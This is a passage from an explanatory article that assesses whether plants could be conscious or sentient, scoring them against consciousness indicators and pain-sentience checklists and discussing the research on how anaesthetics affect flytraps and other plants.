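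They also wounded mutants that lacked parts of the machinery proposed for an active relay, including the calcium channel TPC1, and saw normal waves. But a later review, *Hormone-Mediated Signaling of Reactive Oxygen Species Under Abiotic Stress*, describes wound waves as dependent on TPC1, so the question is still open. Glutamate is probably not the only chemical involved. According to *Glutathione triggers leaf-to-leaf, calcium-based plant defense signaling*, a mutant short of glutathione had weak defence signalling despite plenty of glutamate. Hedrich and Kreuzer describe a third candidate, a group of enzymes that travel through the veins after an insect attack. Mutants without two of these enzymes had much weaker waves, and putting one of the enzymes back into the veins restored the response.

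| Signal | Speed | Time to cover 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Action potential in an animal | 0.5–100 m/s | 0.001–0.2 seconds |
| Action potential in a plant | 0.04–0.6 m/s | 0.2–2.5 seconds |
| Slow wave potential in *Arabidopsis* | 1–1.5 mm/s | about 1–2 minutes |
| Calcium wave along the veins | 0.1–1 mm/s | about 2–17 minutes |
| Calcium wave outside the veins | about 0.01 mm/s, then slower | stays near its source |

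A passive wave can still carry information to distant leaves, as a hormone does. But if Bellandi and colleagues are right, where the wave goes depends largely on the plant's vascular system and the size of the wound, and no other part of the plant has to select it. They also found that drops of glutamate caused calcium waves without switching on the jasmonic acid genes that a wound switches on, so the arrival of calcium alone does not trigger a leaf's defenses.

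### Scoring a plant on the six indicators

Each of the six indicators can be read broadly or narrowly, and whether a plant meets it depends heavily on which reading a researcher uses.

| Indicator | Closest match in a plant | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPT-1: recurrence in the parts that handle input | Calcium that releases more calcium | Met | No evidence |
| RPT-2: organised, integrated representations | Growth that depends on several cues together | Met | No clear evidence |
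| GWT-1: specialised modules working in parallel | Roots, leaves and hairs that sense different things at once | Met | Partly met |
| GWT-2: a limited store that modules compete to enter | A flytrap's 30-second record of one touch | Arguable | No evidence |
| GWT-3: broadcast to all the modules | Wound signals that reach distant leaves | Met | Not met |
| GWT-4: attention that depends on the current state | Pea roots that favour different soil when food is short | Met | No evidence |

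Only some of these verdicts come from people who study plants. Mallatt and colleagues reached the narrow verdict on feedback. Dołęga, Siekierski and Cleeremans, in a 2023 commentary, found no clear evidence in plants of several kinds of integration, which bears on RPT-2. The other verdicts come from applying the definitions by Butlin and colleagues to plant experiments. Neither the experimenters nor the main defenders of research into plant consciousness did this. *Consciousness and cognition in plants* (Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, 2021) discusses five theories of consciousness, but not GWT or RPT.

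### Feedback

A plant easily satisfies RPT-1 if any feedback loop counts as recurrence. In the flytrap's touch-sensitive cells, incoming calcium probably triggers the release of more calcium, which is positive feedback. The hydrogen pumps provide negative feedback, because a rise in voltage makes them work harder and bring it down again. Cells in a liver or a yeast colony also regulate themselves with feedback, so on this reading the indicator has a likelihood ratio of 1 among organisms and is no evidence that a plant is conscious.

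Lamme's theory specifically requires feedback from later stages of perception to earlier ones. Mallatt and colleagues point out that researchers easily record this two-way electrical signaling in the brains of conscious people but have never detected it in any part of a plant, where they have found only forward signals.

Mallatt and colleagues consider one possible exception. Legumes such as peas and beans house useful bacteria in root swellings called nodules, and their roots and shoots exchange signals that control how the nodules form. They discount this loop because most of its steps are chemical, not electrical. That is a weak reason if computational functionalism is true. A better reason is that the loop regulates growth, much as a thermostat regulates a boiler, and does not help build a perception.

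The failure to detect feedback in plants is also weaker evidence of its absence than it sounds. Mallatt and colleagues say that scientists understand electrical signalling far less well in plants than in animals. If researchers have rarely looked in ways that would reveal feedback, they would probably have missed it even if it exists. If plants do lack this kind of recurrence, they also fail the three indicators that depend on RPT-1.

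### Integrated representations

Plants respond to combinations of cues. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo describe a grass, *Calamagrostis canadiensis*, that grows preferentially towards places with both light and warm soil. Dodder, a parasitic vine, uses chemical and light cues together to find a good host and tell how near it is. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo argue that such behaviour cannot be a set of separate responses to single stimuli.

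The grass result does not establish this. Suppose light adds two units of growth and warmth adds one. The grass will then grow most where it gets both, even if no part of it represents a warm, bright place.

An experiment with velvetleaf, a common weed, is harder to explain this way. When a plant grew alone, its roots spread widely regardless of where the nutrients were. When it had a competing neighbour, the spread depended on where the nutrients were. The effect of one cue changed with the other, which a fixed sum of separate effects cannot produce. A simple chemical switch could produce it, however, if signals from the neighbour made the roots more sensitive to nutrients. That would not satisfy RPT-2, which requires an organised representation of the neighbour and the nutrients together.

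The most striking candidate is *Boquila trifoliolata*, a climbing vine whose leaves copy the size, shape and colour of those of the plant that supports it. One vine can imitate two different hosts in turn without touching them. František Baluška and Stefano Mancuso have suggested that the vine has a primitive kind of vision. If it formed an image of a leaf, this would be good evidence of an organised representation. But other botanists have proposed that airborne chemicals or genes transferred from the host explain the mimicry, and Segundo-Ortin and Calvo themselves call the vision hypothesis the more radical one.

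### Modules in parallel

GWT-1 is the indicator that plants meet most convincingly. A plant's organs work at the same time, and some of them detect particular things. *Arabidopsis* leaf hairs pick up the vibrations of a chewing caterpillar, and the plant responds by making toxins, but it does not respond this way to vibrations from wind or insect song. The flowers of one evening primrose species make sweeter nectar after exposure to sounds at the frequencies of a flying bee. Even the two cells on either side of a leaf's breathing pore respond independently, according to Hedrich and Kreuzer.

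A plant's parts differ from one another less than the modules of a human mind, which has separate modules for faces, speech and memories. A plant's many root tips, for example, do much the same job. It is also unclear whether a leaf hair that responds to one vibration processes information in the relevant sense or is just a selective sensor. In any case, Butlin and colleagues think meeting GWT-1 alone does little to raise the probability of consciousness.

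### A limited store

The shared vascular tissue has a limited capacity to carry signals. After one slow wave potential, a plant cannot produce another for at least ten minutes, and sometimes for several hours, so a second wound in that time might not trigger its own electrical signal. But this limit favours the earliest signal, whereas attention would favour a strong or important one.

The flytrap has something closer to a store, since it keeps a record of one touch for about 30 seconds. The record contains very little information, because touch, heat, cold and a high-voltage shock all produce the same kind of action potential in the trap. A single pulse therefore does not indicate its cause, and different contents do not compete for a place in the store. Damage, however, produces a different pattern, a short burst of action potentials followed by a slow calcium wave.

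Action potentials resemble ignition in that both happen fully once a threshold is passed and otherwise not at all. This is weak evidence of a global workspace, because many animal tissues other than nerves also produce action potentials, and Mallatt and colleagues note that these have no role in processing information. The resemblance may also not extend to all plants. Hedrich and Kreuzer write that *Arabidopsis* lacks all-or-nothing action potentials, though they also cite a report that a single touch sets off one action potential in it.

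Root tips may also compete for the plant's limited sugar, but a root that gets less sugar can still affect the rest of the plant by sending up water or hormones. In GWT, information that loses the competition stays in its own module. Botanists would need to find something similar in plants to show that plants have a workspace.

### Broadcast

When a caterpillar bites one leaf, other leaves can raise their defences within minutes. This response is the strongest reason for comparing plants with a global workspace, and it meets GWT-3 if the indicator is read broadly.

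Body-wide signalling lacks the selection that GWT-2 requires. Adrenaline reaches most of the human body, for example, but that doesn't make the bloodstream a workspace. In a plant, any sufficiently large wound sends out chemicals, and the possible messages don't compete to reach the other organs.

A workspace also requires the receiving parts to use the information in their own ways. If a plant had one, it would send out one selected piece of information, such as "something is chewing the upper leaves", and the roots, flowers and leaves would each use it differently. The chewed leaf would receive it too, and this would change how the leaf processes its own input. Experiments so far mostly show one family of responses, defence against attack, switching on in many parts of the plant.

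Plant signals also fail to reach some of the modules. Slow wave potentials fade with distance, and Mallatt and colleagues conclude that they cannot travel from one end of a plant to the other. In the flytrap, a touch signal spreads across the trap but not into its rim or spines.

Flytraps stop closing under anaesthesia, and some researchers suggest that the drug might remove a plant's awareness as it removes ours. Hedrich and Kreuzer give a more local explanation. Under ether, a touch still raises calcium in the trigger hair, but the signal does not leave the hair, probably because ether blocks a receptor there. The flytrap therefore loses the forward signal, not the return signals that anaesthetised animals lose. This would keep the trap open whether or not the plant was ever aware of anything.

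### Attention that depends on current state

Researchers split the roots of pea plants between two pots, one with a constant supply of nutrients and the other with a varying supply. The peas grew more roots in the constant pot if it held enough for the plant's needs. If it did not, they grew more in the variable pot, as a hungry animal might take a risk. The effect of the same soil therefore depended on the plant's condition.

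The experiment is also good evidence that distant parts of a plant affect one another, since conditions in one pot changed growth in the other. But the plant's overall nutrient level could cause this without any shared message about the two pots, just as low blood sugar affects many human organs at once. Almost every living thing responds differently when it is short of food, so on this broad reading GWT-4 distinguishes between organisms no better than simple feedback does.

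On the narrow reading, the system must use its workspace to consult one module after another during a complex task. A climbing bean comes closest to this. Its shoot circles through the air and bends towards a pole, and if it misses, it straightens and repeats the movement. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo take this as a sign that the plant controls its movement to reach a goal. The repeated attempts show that the movement is not fixed in advance, but they could result from one growth rule applied repeatedly. By contrast, the dinner-party planner imagined by Butlin and colleagues chooses what to consult next based on what has just turned up.

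### The dispute over integration

Segundo-Ortin and Calvo argue that whether plants are conscious deserves research, and that dismissing the question because plants lack brains assumes the answer. They do not claim to have shown that plants are conscious. Calvo, who directs a plant behaviour laboratory at the University of Murcia, goes further in *What Is It Like to Be a Plant?*, where he holds that plants "lack none of the functional structures that are supposedly needed" for consciousness.

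They argue that something in a plant must combine information from its parts, because the plant balances light, water, salt, temperature and neighbours at the same time and grows as a coherent whole. The obvious candidate is the vascular system, which connects the whole plant and carries electrical signals. Plants also contain glutamate, dopamine, serotonin and other chemicals that animals use as neurotransmitters. Calvo and the neuroscientist Karl Friston have proposed that cells deep in the phloem, the tissue that carries sugar, could hold a model of the environment while cells near the growing tips report errors in its predictions. If they are right, plants would meet the indicator for predictive processing and therefore RPT-1 as well. However, Calvo and Friston have not recorded such a system at work.

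Mallatt and colleagues reply with a long list of differences between plants and nervous systems, some more relevant to the indicators than others. They stress that plant signals depend on hydrogen ions and animal signals on sodium. This difference should not trouble a functionalist, who thinks the ions matter only if they change the computation. They also argue that plant action potentials evolved to adjust the water pressure in cells. That may be true, but the flytrap's counting shows that a plant can also use them to carry information.

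Their arguments about wiring are stronger. An average human neuron contacts about 10,000 others, whereas the phloem in a stem consists mostly of parallel, unbranched strands. Cross-links join the strands in places, and some proponents compare these with the connections in a brain. But young stem segments and seedlings lack the cross-links, and seedlings already show many of the behaviours that proponents attribute to consciousness. So the cross-links cannot be producing those behaviours, though they might still add something in an older plant.

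Other proponents look for a centre of integration in the root tip. In maize, growth pushes all the cells out of the proposed region about every 4.7 hours, which Mallatt and colleagues consider incompatible with a stable network. A pattern of activity could in principle outlast the cells that carry it, but only if each new cell took over the connections of the one it replaced.

Dołęga, Siekierski and Cleeremans accept that plants might in principle be sentient, but argue that showing it would take more than behaviour like that of sentient animals. Researchers would also have to find mechanisms in plants that do the same job as those behind the animals' behaviour. Dołęga and colleagues look for integration between an organism's own states and movements, its surroundings and its memory. They see no clear evidence of it in plants, so they regard plant sentience as a fascinating speculation.

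Calvo's laboratory responded to this and other criticism in *Plant sentience revisited*, which warns against double standards. The warning is fair if critics dismiss the kind of evidence in plants that they accept in animals. It is less effective against Dołęga and colleagues, because researchers have found mechanisms of this kind in mammals but are still looking for them in plants.

Measuring integration directly might make the dispute depend less on analogy. *A litmus test for plant consciousness* proposes recording calcium waves and the voltage of the phloem on a common clock, then calculating, among other things, how much information the two signals carry together that neither carries alone. But the experiments by Bellandi and colleagues suggest that calcium and voltage may both change because the same chemical is flowing past, so a close match between them would not show that any part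 of the plant had combined the signals.

### Are plants too slow?

People who accept animal sentience often refuse to extend it to plants, and the philosopher of science Alessio Plebe thinks one reason is the difference in time scale. A wound signal moving at a millimetre per second takes 200 seconds to cross a 10-centimetre plant and return, nearly 700 times as long as the roughly 300 milliseconds before ignition begins in a human brain.

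Plebe replies that slowness does not rule out sentience in a form that is hard for us to imagine. Computational functionalism supports this reply, because it holds that consciousness depends on the steps of a process, and a computer running a program slowly still goes through the same steps. The intuition that a living thing must move quickly to feel anything may only reflect the speeds at which we can notice movement.

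Speed could still matter indirectly, because the feedback RPT describes has to arrive while the earlier stage is still responding to the stimulus. A small plant could manage this, since a slow wave potential can last more than five minutes and the round trip takes just over three. In a tree 10 metres tall, the signal would need almost three hours to go one way and would fade long before it arrived. Slow signalling also limits how much a plant could process. With at least ten minutes between slow wave potentials, it could send no more than 144 in a day.

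Those limits apply much less to action potentials, which can cross a two-centimetre flytrap in half a second or less. Someone who rejects computational functionalism might still say that consciousness needs a fast physical process. But a minimum speed that separates plants from animals would be hard to set, because the fastest plant action potentials travel at 0.6 metres per second, slightly faster than the slowest pain signals in human nerves.

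## How does a plant score on a checklist made for animals?

Researchers who study animal welfare usually look for signs of pain rather than a workspace or feedback loops. A team led by Birch developed one influential checklist when it reviewed the evidence on octopuses, crabs and their relatives for the British government in 2021. The team hoped that others would apply it to more groups of organisms. The list is hard to apply to plants because half of the criteria concern the nervous system.

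### The eight criteria and the grades

Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, explain the list and apply it to crabs, lobsters and shrimps. They use "sentience" for any felt experience, including sights and smells, but concentrate on pain because it matters so much for animal welfare policy. An animal can meet eight criteria:

1. It has nociceptors, which are receptors that respond to harmful stimuli.
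2. It has brain regions that can integrate information from different senses.
3. Neural pathways connect its nociceptors to those brain regions.
4. Chemicals that act on the nervous system change its responses to harm, as they would if they altered a feeling of pain. They may be the animal's own neurotransmitters or drugs such as painkillers.
5. It trades off harm against reward, flexibly enough to suggest that it compares the two on a common scale.
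6. It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending or guarding a wound, in a way that suggests it represents where the injury is.
7. It learns to link harmful stimuli with neutral ones, or learns new ways to avoid harm.
8. When injured, it shows that it values a painkiller, for example by learning to take it or by choosing it over food.

Habituation does not count towards the seventh criterion. Neither does sensitisation, in which an earlier encounter with a stimulus makes an animal react more strongly to it.

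The team rates its confidence that the animal meets each criterion, based on the quality and reliability of the evidence. It then counts the criteria rated high or very high and turns the total into a grade.

| Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Grade |
|---|---|
| 7 or 8 | Very strong evidence of sentience |
| 5 or 6 | Strong evidence |
| 3 or 4 | Substantial evidence |
| 2 | Some evidence |
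| 0 or 1 | Sentience unknown or unlikely |

In the 2021 review, octopuses met seven of the eight criteria and so received the top grade. The exception was trade-offs, where the team had only medium confidence. True crabs met five, which counted as strong evidence. Lobsters, crayfish and the group that includes hermit crabs met three, which counted as substantial evidence. The case for penaeid shrimps, a group that includes many farmed prawns, was weaker, mainly because there had been little research on them. In the review, low confidence means that the evidence is weak, not that the animal would probably fail the criterion.

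Crump and colleagues do not regard any single criterion as conclusive. They concede that a non-sentient animal could easily have nociceptors, and they think nociceptors raise the probability of pain only slightly, as eyes do for conscious vision. The grade nevertheless gives every criterion the same weight. Jablonka and Ginsburg, in *Pain sentience criteria and their grading*, object that some criteria are uninformative and others depend on one another. For instance, an animal cannot meet the third without meeting the first two. Jablonka and Ginsburg would rely on flexible learning and the ability to prioritise, together with evidence about how the animal's brain is organised.

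### Why the list mixes nerves and behaviour

The list revises seven criteria for pain that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics published in 1991. Crump and colleagues think the older list was too narrow in some places and too easy to satisfy in others.

The earlier checklist was too narrow because its neural criteria described vertebrate nervous systems. One criterion required opioid receptors, although an animal might regulate its responses to injury with different chemicals. Another gave special weight to a structure like the human cerebral cortex. Crump and colleagues point out that crustaceans can see even though their eyes are very unlike a mammal's, and a brain with an unfamiliar layout might likewise support feeling.

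The behavioural criteria were too easy to meet. One required only that an animal respond to harm much as a human would. But when people touch a hot stove, a reflex pulls the hand away before they feel any pain, so a similar withdrawal in an animal does not indicate pain. Another criterion could be met by persistent reactions and reluctance to go through a procedure again. Sensitisation could produce both, and it occurs in jellyfish and sea anemones, which have no central nervous system.

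A list with only neural criteria would favour animals with brains like ours, and one with only behavioural criteria would count reflexes as evidence. The new list therefore has four of each kind, but the behavioural criteria still depend on ideas about nervous systems. Crump and colleagues count trade-offs and self-protection only when these suggest centralised processing, and they consider a criterion badly chosen if animals without a central nervous system can pass it. They did this to avoid false positives among animals, but it also makes it harder for a plant to pass.

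### A plant's marks

The table applies Crump and colleagues' definitions to research on plants. *Anesthetics and plants* (Draguhn, Mallatt and Robinson, 2020) supports the negative verdicts on nociceptors and brain regions. The candidates for the fourth and eighth criteria come from a dispute over anaesthetics.

| Criterion | Closest match in a plant | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Receptors that respond to glutamate from a wound | Fails on a strict reading | No specialised nerve endings |
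| 2. Integrative brain regions | The vascular system | Fails | No brain |
| 3. Pathways from nociceptors to the brain | Veins that carry wound signals | Fails | No neurons or brain |
| 4. Effects of painkillers and similar chemicals | Ether, which stops responses to wounds | Arguable | No nervous system, and the effects are very broad |
| 5. Trade-offs between harm and reward | Pea roots that favour different soil when food is short | Not shown | Lack of evidence |
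| 6. Flexible self-protection | Defences that switch on around a wound | Not shown | Lack of evidence |
| 7. Associative learning about harm | Disputed conditioning experiments | Not shown | Lack of evidence |
| 8. Valuing a painkiller when injured | Ethylene that stressed plants produce | Not shown | Lack of evidence |

Plants clearly detect damage, so whether they meet the first criterion depends on what counts as a nociceptor. In mammals, nociceptors are nerve endings with many kinds of receptor molecule, which respond to cuts, extreme temperatures or acid. Draguhn and colleagues say that plants definitely have no nociceptive cells and most probably lack the receptor molecules typical of them. Plants do have channels that respond to acidity and to mechanical force, but animals also use force-sensitive channels for touch, hearing and balance, so these channels alone do not amount to a system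 for detecting harm. The glutamate receptors that *Arabidopsis* needs for a normal wound response are better candidates. A reader who counts any receptor that responds to damage could say that the plant meets this criterion, though it would then be the least informative one on the list.

A plant fails the next two criteria because both require a brain, and no experiment on its behaviour could change that. It loses two marks for one missing organ, since an organism without a brain cannot have pathways leading to one.

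Draguhn and colleagues describe several components of human pain that depend on partly different brain regions, including locating the injury, judging how dangerous it is and finding the pain unpleasant. Some people feel pain without finding it unpleasant, and others suffer from a pain they cannot locate. Pain can also occur without any injury. Detecting damage is therefore not enough for pain in humans, and an organism without a brain would need something else to produce these other components.

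A plant could, however, in principle meet the behavioural criteria. The pea root experiment comes closest to showing a trade-off, but the plants were choosing between steady and variable supplies of nutrients, with no harm to weigh against a reward. Crump and colleagues also don't count it as a trade-off when one stimulus merely suppresses the response to another, which sea anemones can do.

Birch (2023), in *Disentangling sentience from developmental plasticity*, also argues that plants adjusting their growth to their circumstances is not evidence of sentience, since nobody treats it as evidence in animals. Human bones, for example, thicken under load, but we do not say that they chose to. Birch argues that words like "decision" are metaphors when botanists apply them to growing roots. Excluding growth leaves little to test, because growth is most of what a plant does, but that does not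 make growth evidence of sentience. Evidence from trade-offs is open to dispute even in animals. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, discuss critics who question exactly how trade-offs are connected to sentience.

The sixth criterion requires an organism to represent where it is hurt. A plant can respond at the site of an injury without representing its location, because the damaged tissue releases chemicals there. Human blood likewise clots at a cut without the brain having to locate it. Better evidence would be a plant that responded to the same wound differently depending on its situation, or that tried something else when its first response failed. In *Sensitive or sentient*, an editorial on the dispute, Nick (2021) asks whether a plant has a body as an animal does, or is closer to a collective of fairly independent cells. If it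 is a collective, there may be no single subject whose injury the plant could represent.

Botanists disagree about whether plants can learn by association, and Draguhn and colleagues report that no one has shown operant learning, which is learning from the results of one's own actions, in plants. Plants have therefore not been shown to meet the seventh criterion.

On a strict reading, a plant meets none of the eight criteria with high confidence, so its grade is "unknown or unlikely". A generous scorer might ignore the references to nerves and count the first and fourth criteria as met, which would raise the grade to "some evidence". A plant's grade is much less stable than a crab's because it depends almost entirely on how the scorer reads two definitions.

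The criteria that require organs plants lack also limit how high a plant could score. Even if a plant could meet none of the neural criteria, which make up half the list, it would score four by passing every behavioural test. That is enough for "substantial evidence" and one more than a lobster received. Plants fall short of that score because the behavioural evidence is missing. Birch writes that it is hard to overstate the contrast with octopuses, in which researchers have clearly demonstrated pain markers first developed for mammals.

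### What ether does to a flytrap

The effects of anaesthetics on plants bear on the fourth criterion and have also become a major argument for plant consciousness. In the nineteenth century, Charles Darwin saw chloroform and ether affect the traps of sundews and Venus flytraps, and the French physiologist Claude Bernard found that ether vapour completely immobilised the leaves of *Mimosa pudica*, which normally fold when touched. According to the 2024 review *Touch, light, wounding*, all these plants recovered within minutes once the anaesthetic was gone.

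Bernard concluded that plants and animals must share something essential that anaesthetics disrupt. In 2018 Ken Yokawa, František Baluška and colleagues revived the subject with a study showing that anaesthetics stop several kinds of plant movement and block action potentials in the flytrap. Draguhn and colleagues list further effects of anaesthesia: seeds fail to germinate, seedlings accumulate less chlorophyll, and cells no longer recycle parts of their outer membranes normally. Ether also impairs signalling by jasmonate.

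Later studies have worked out how ether stops particular responses. Scherzer, Huang and colleagues, including Yokawa, studied the trigger-hair failure that Hedrich and Kreuzer describe in *Ether anesthetics prevents touch-induced trigger hair calcium-electrical signals excite the Venus flytrap* (2022). Anaesthetised seedlings do not bend towards light because ether disrupts the movement of the hormone auxin, according to *Diethyl ether anesthesia inhibits phototropic response in Arabidopsis thaliana* (July 2026). Auxin normally builds up on a seedling's shaded side and makes the cells there grow longer, which bends the seedling towards the light.

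Ether triggers some responses in plants as well as switching others off, so an anaesthetised plant still reacts to one feature of its surroundings, the ether itself. In the 2022 study *Diethyl ether anesthesia induces transient cytosolic [Ca2+] increase*, ether briefly raised the calcium inside *Arabidopsis* cells and caused the plants to make heat shock proteins, which help protect cells under stress. The plants' photosynthetic machinery then tolerated heat better.

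### Do anaesthetics show that a plant was aware?

Proponents reason that if ether takes away awareness in humans, it may do the same in plants that stop responding. Baluška and Yokawa (2021), in *Anaesthetics and plants*, write only that a loss of awareness in plants "could also be hypothesised". *The CBC theory and its entailments* (2023), which defends the idea that every cell is conscious, goes further and includes sensitivity to anaesthetics in a case for plant consciousness that it calls compelling.

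Draguhn and colleagues reply that anaesthetics affect parts that nearly all living cells share. The drugs alter many kinds of protein channel in cell membranes, in organisms from bacteria to humans, and probably also alter the membrane's fatty layer. They disrupt microtubules, the fine tubes that help give a cell its structure, and an enzyme complex that mitochondria need to supply energy. A plant cell could hardly function normally with all of these impaired, which is enough to explain why the plant stops moving.

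Draguhn and colleagues explain that anaesthetics also break down the coordination between neurons in particular areas of the human brain, rather than simply silencing every neuron. This coordination includes the feedback that anaesthetised animals lose. Plants have no such network to disrupt. Draguhn and colleagues add that if plants reacted chemically to antidepressants, nobody would conclude that plants suffer from depression.

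Baluška and Yokawa accept that anaesthetics seem to affect many proteins and molecules, but do not think this should exclude plants from experiments on how the drugs work. They point to PLD2, an enzyme in the membranes of neurons that recent research identifies as a target of anaesthetics. *Arabidopsis* has a related enzyme in similar patches of membrane, and botanists already have the genetic tools to study it. This is a good argument for using plants to investigate how ether blocks electrical signals, but it does not show that plants are aware. Draguhn and colleagues allow that plant studies might help explain what anaesthetics do to particular molecules or cells, though they know of no prominent example.

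The two sides also disagree about neurotransmitters. In animals, glutamate excites neurons, GABA inhibits them, and anaesthetics act on the receptors for both. Baluška and Yokawa point out that in plants, too, glutamate makes membranes more excitable and GABA makes them less so. Draguhn and colleagues answer that the plant GABA receptor evolved separately from the animal one and differs from it in many structural details, so an anaesthetic might not bind to it. Proponents have acknowledged that they cannot identify which plant protein an anaesthetic acts on when it blocks an electrical signal.

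Even if the chemistry is unsettled, how much the result should change our estimate depends on how often anaesthetics also work on organisms that aren't conscious. If they stop the responses of every living thing, conscious or not, the likelihood ratio is 1 and our estimate should stay the same. If they work on all conscious organisms and 90% of the others, a 10% prior probability that plants are conscious rises to only 11%. Someone who already thinks all living things are conscious will find the results consistent with that view, but the results cannot persuade anyone else, because we would expect the same results if plants feel nothing.

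In humans, a drug can also remove a response without removing consciousness. A dentist's local anaesthetic stops nerve endings from sending signals, so the patient does not flinch but stays awake. A flytrap under ether is more like the numb tooth than a patient under general anaesthesia, because the signal fails near where it starts. We know that general anaesthetics remove consciousness in humans partly because patients can report afterwards that they felt nothing, but a flytrap that recovers from ether only starts closing again and cannot give such a report.

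For similar reasons, ether is poor evidence for the fourth criterion. Crump and colleagues require a drug to change an animal's response to harm specifically, not just make it less active, but ether also stops seeds from germinating and seedlings from bending to light. Crump and colleagues would give a little weight to a drug that merely dampens damage receptors if it also relieves pain in humans, because that could point to a shared pain mechanism. Plants lack the nerves that such a mechanism would involve.

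### Could a plant relieve its own pain?

Nick points to a more interesting chemical, methyl salicylate, which stressed plants produce themselves. It counteracts jasmonate, so it can suppress the response to a wound. This effect is more specific than that of ether, and it resembles the part of the fourth criterion that concerns an animal's own neurotransmitters. But hormones often counteract each other without relieving a feeling, as insulin and glucagon do when they control human blood sugar.

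Baluška has suggested that stressed plants might make anaesthetics to relieve their own pain, in which case they might meet the eighth criterion. The main example is ethylene, a gas that plants release under stress and that surgeons used as a general anaesthetic in the early twentieth century. Baluška and Yokawa also mention menthol, which has general anaesthetic effects similar to those of the drug propofol.

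Draguhn and colleagues think the suggestion that plants make their own pain relief may be worth testing experimentally. They doubt that ethylene serves this purpose because it acts as an ordinary hormone, helping plants tolerate drought, cold and salt, and because plants make it throughout their lives, even when uninjured. Nick adds that many of the plant chemicals that relieve pain in humans, such as the opiates in poppies, act on the animals that eat the plant. Baluška and Yokawa note that anaesthetics are especially abundant in ripe fruit, which plants have evolved for animals to eat. This fits an effect on the animal better than pain relief for the plant.

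Producing a chemical after an injury also does not meet the eighth criterion, which concerns what an animal will do to get a painkiller. A plant might come closer if it grew more roots into soil containing such a chemical when wounded than when healthy. Researchers would then have to rule out that the chemical simply helped damaged tissue heal.

Baluška's other reasons for suspecting plant pain include the way roots grow away from danger, as though they had negative feelings about it. Draguhn and colleagues point out that bacteria also avoid harmful conditions, and most scientists think bacteria feel nothing. Nick suggests calling plants "sensitive", which hardly anyone would dispute, and treating whether they are "sentient" as a separate question. The anaesthetic experiments provide good evidence about how plants sense things but almost none about whether they feel.

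### A stricter test

Mallatt and colleagues offer a different test in their paper criticising claims of plant consciousness. They divide basic consciousness into two kinds and propose one marker for each. The first kind is experiencing an image of the world. The second is having good or bad feelings, which corresponds to sentience in the narrower sense.

The marker for image-based experience is an internal map of the surroundings. In human vision, for instance, neighbouring points in a scene activate neighbouring points in the brain's early visual areas, which preserves the layout. Mallatt and colleagues also look for behaviour that depends on such a map, and cite an experiment on jumping spiders as an example.

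Each spider began on top of a tall cylinder, where it could see two raised perches, one holding prey. To reach the prey, it had to climb down to the ground, where it could no longer see the prey, and choose between two routes along bent poles. The prey was sealed in clear plastic, so the spider could not smell it. Spiders new to the apparatus chose the correct route significantly more often than the wrong one, usually two to four times as often. They must have kept some record of where the prey was and which path led there.

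According to Mallatt and colleagues, plants have only been shown to follow trails. A root grows along a gradient of nutrients or moisture, and a shoot circles until it meets a support. They compare this with the nematode *C. elegans*, an animal they regard as non-conscious, which searches in a regular pattern when it loses the trail of its food. But no plant experiment had removed the trail as the spider experiment did, so although plants have not passed the test, the comparison does not show that they would fail it.

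The marker for good and bad feelings is an advanced ability to learn from the rewards and punishments that follow one's own actions. Mallatt and colleagues say "advanced" to exclude rat spinal cords that learn without a brain. In one experiment, whenever the rat's leg drooped, an electrode on the foot dipped into salt water, completing a circuit that shocked the leg and made it lift. Over many cycles, the leg stayed up longer. The cord had learned from the results of the leg's movement, but only for one kind of response. A rat with an intact brain can also learn to press a lever for food, an action it first performed by accident.

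Mallatt and colleagues conclude that only vertebrates, arthropods (the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs) and cephalopods such as octopuses meet their test. Plants meet neither half of it. These results largely agree with those from Birch's eight criteria, but the test is more demanding because, unlike Birch's list, it doesn't count simple learning about harm.

The stricter test excludes spinal cords more reliably, but it may also exclude some conscious organisms. Mallatt and colleagues define basic consciousness as any experience at all, however faint or fleeting, yet they test for it with complex abilities. An organism that felt dim discomfort but could not learn new actions from it would be conscious by their definition and still fail their test. Passing is therefore more informative than failing. A map alone is not sufficient either, because the sensor in a digital camera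 also preserves the layout of a scene. The case for the markers in animals rests partly on Mallatt and colleagues' existing view that consciousness emerges from complex networks of neurons. Someone who doubts this view has less reason to accept their verdict on plants.

### Emotion without feeling

Forsman and Jussila (2026), in *Plant emotion revisited*, agree with the critics that plants feel nothing, but think plants have emotions. They reviewed research on plant emotion, including the most cited works, and concluded that earlier writers were wrong to look for human emotions such as fear. They propose a plant-specific signalling system, *emotus plantarum*, that coordinates a plant's responses to its surroundings the way emotions coordinate an animal's.

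Forsman and Jussila take their model from "core affect", which psychologists describe as a basic bodily state that ranges from pleasant to unpleasant and from activated to calm. Humans can feel this state, but Forsman and Jussila note that automatic emotional processes can also occur without awareness. They suggest that a plant, having no brain, could have the bodily part of emotion without the experience. What other researchers call learning, memory and decision-making in plants would then be functions of this emotional system and not signs of a mind.

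It is reasonable to think that emotion and feeling can separate, but it is less clear that plants have emotion even in this reduced sense. Forsman and Jussila argue that because plants lack a nervous system, signalling that resembles one probably indicates an emotional system. But it could be neither a nervous system nor an emotional one, like the hormones that regulate digestion. They suggest detecting the system by measuring electrical signals, yet a flytrap's action potential does not even indicate its cause. Such a signal might show that the plant is activated, but not that anything is good or bad for it. Their review also groups Mallatt and colleagues with writers who present plants as sentient participants in the world, although Mallatt and colleagues argue the opposite.

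The proposal is right that a plant could pass the behavioural criteria without being sentient, because an unfelt process could weigh harm against reward and guide what the plant does next. But the same could be true of a crab that passes them. Forsman and Jussila rule out feeling in plants because plants have no brain, so their conclusion depends on assuming that feeling requires one.

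## Can plants learn in the ways the checklists count?

Plants have no brains, but an experiment could show that a plant learns, and the lists of indicators by Crump and colleagues, Mallatt and colleagues, and Butlin and colleagues all include some kind of learning.

Learning matters because it separates behaviour an individual has acquired from behaviour its species evolved. A root that grows towards water may only be following an evolved rule. But if it grew towards a humming sound only after the sound had repeatedly come before water, it would have learned from those earlier events. Feelings also seem to help humans learn, as when someone who has burned a hand remembers the pain and keeps away from the stove.

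### Four kinds of learning

In habituation, a response weakens as a harmless stimulus recurs. People who move next to a railway, for example, soon stop waking up for the trains. In sensitisation, a response strengthens, as when someone who has just had a fright jumps at a small noise. Neither requires the organism to connect one event with another.

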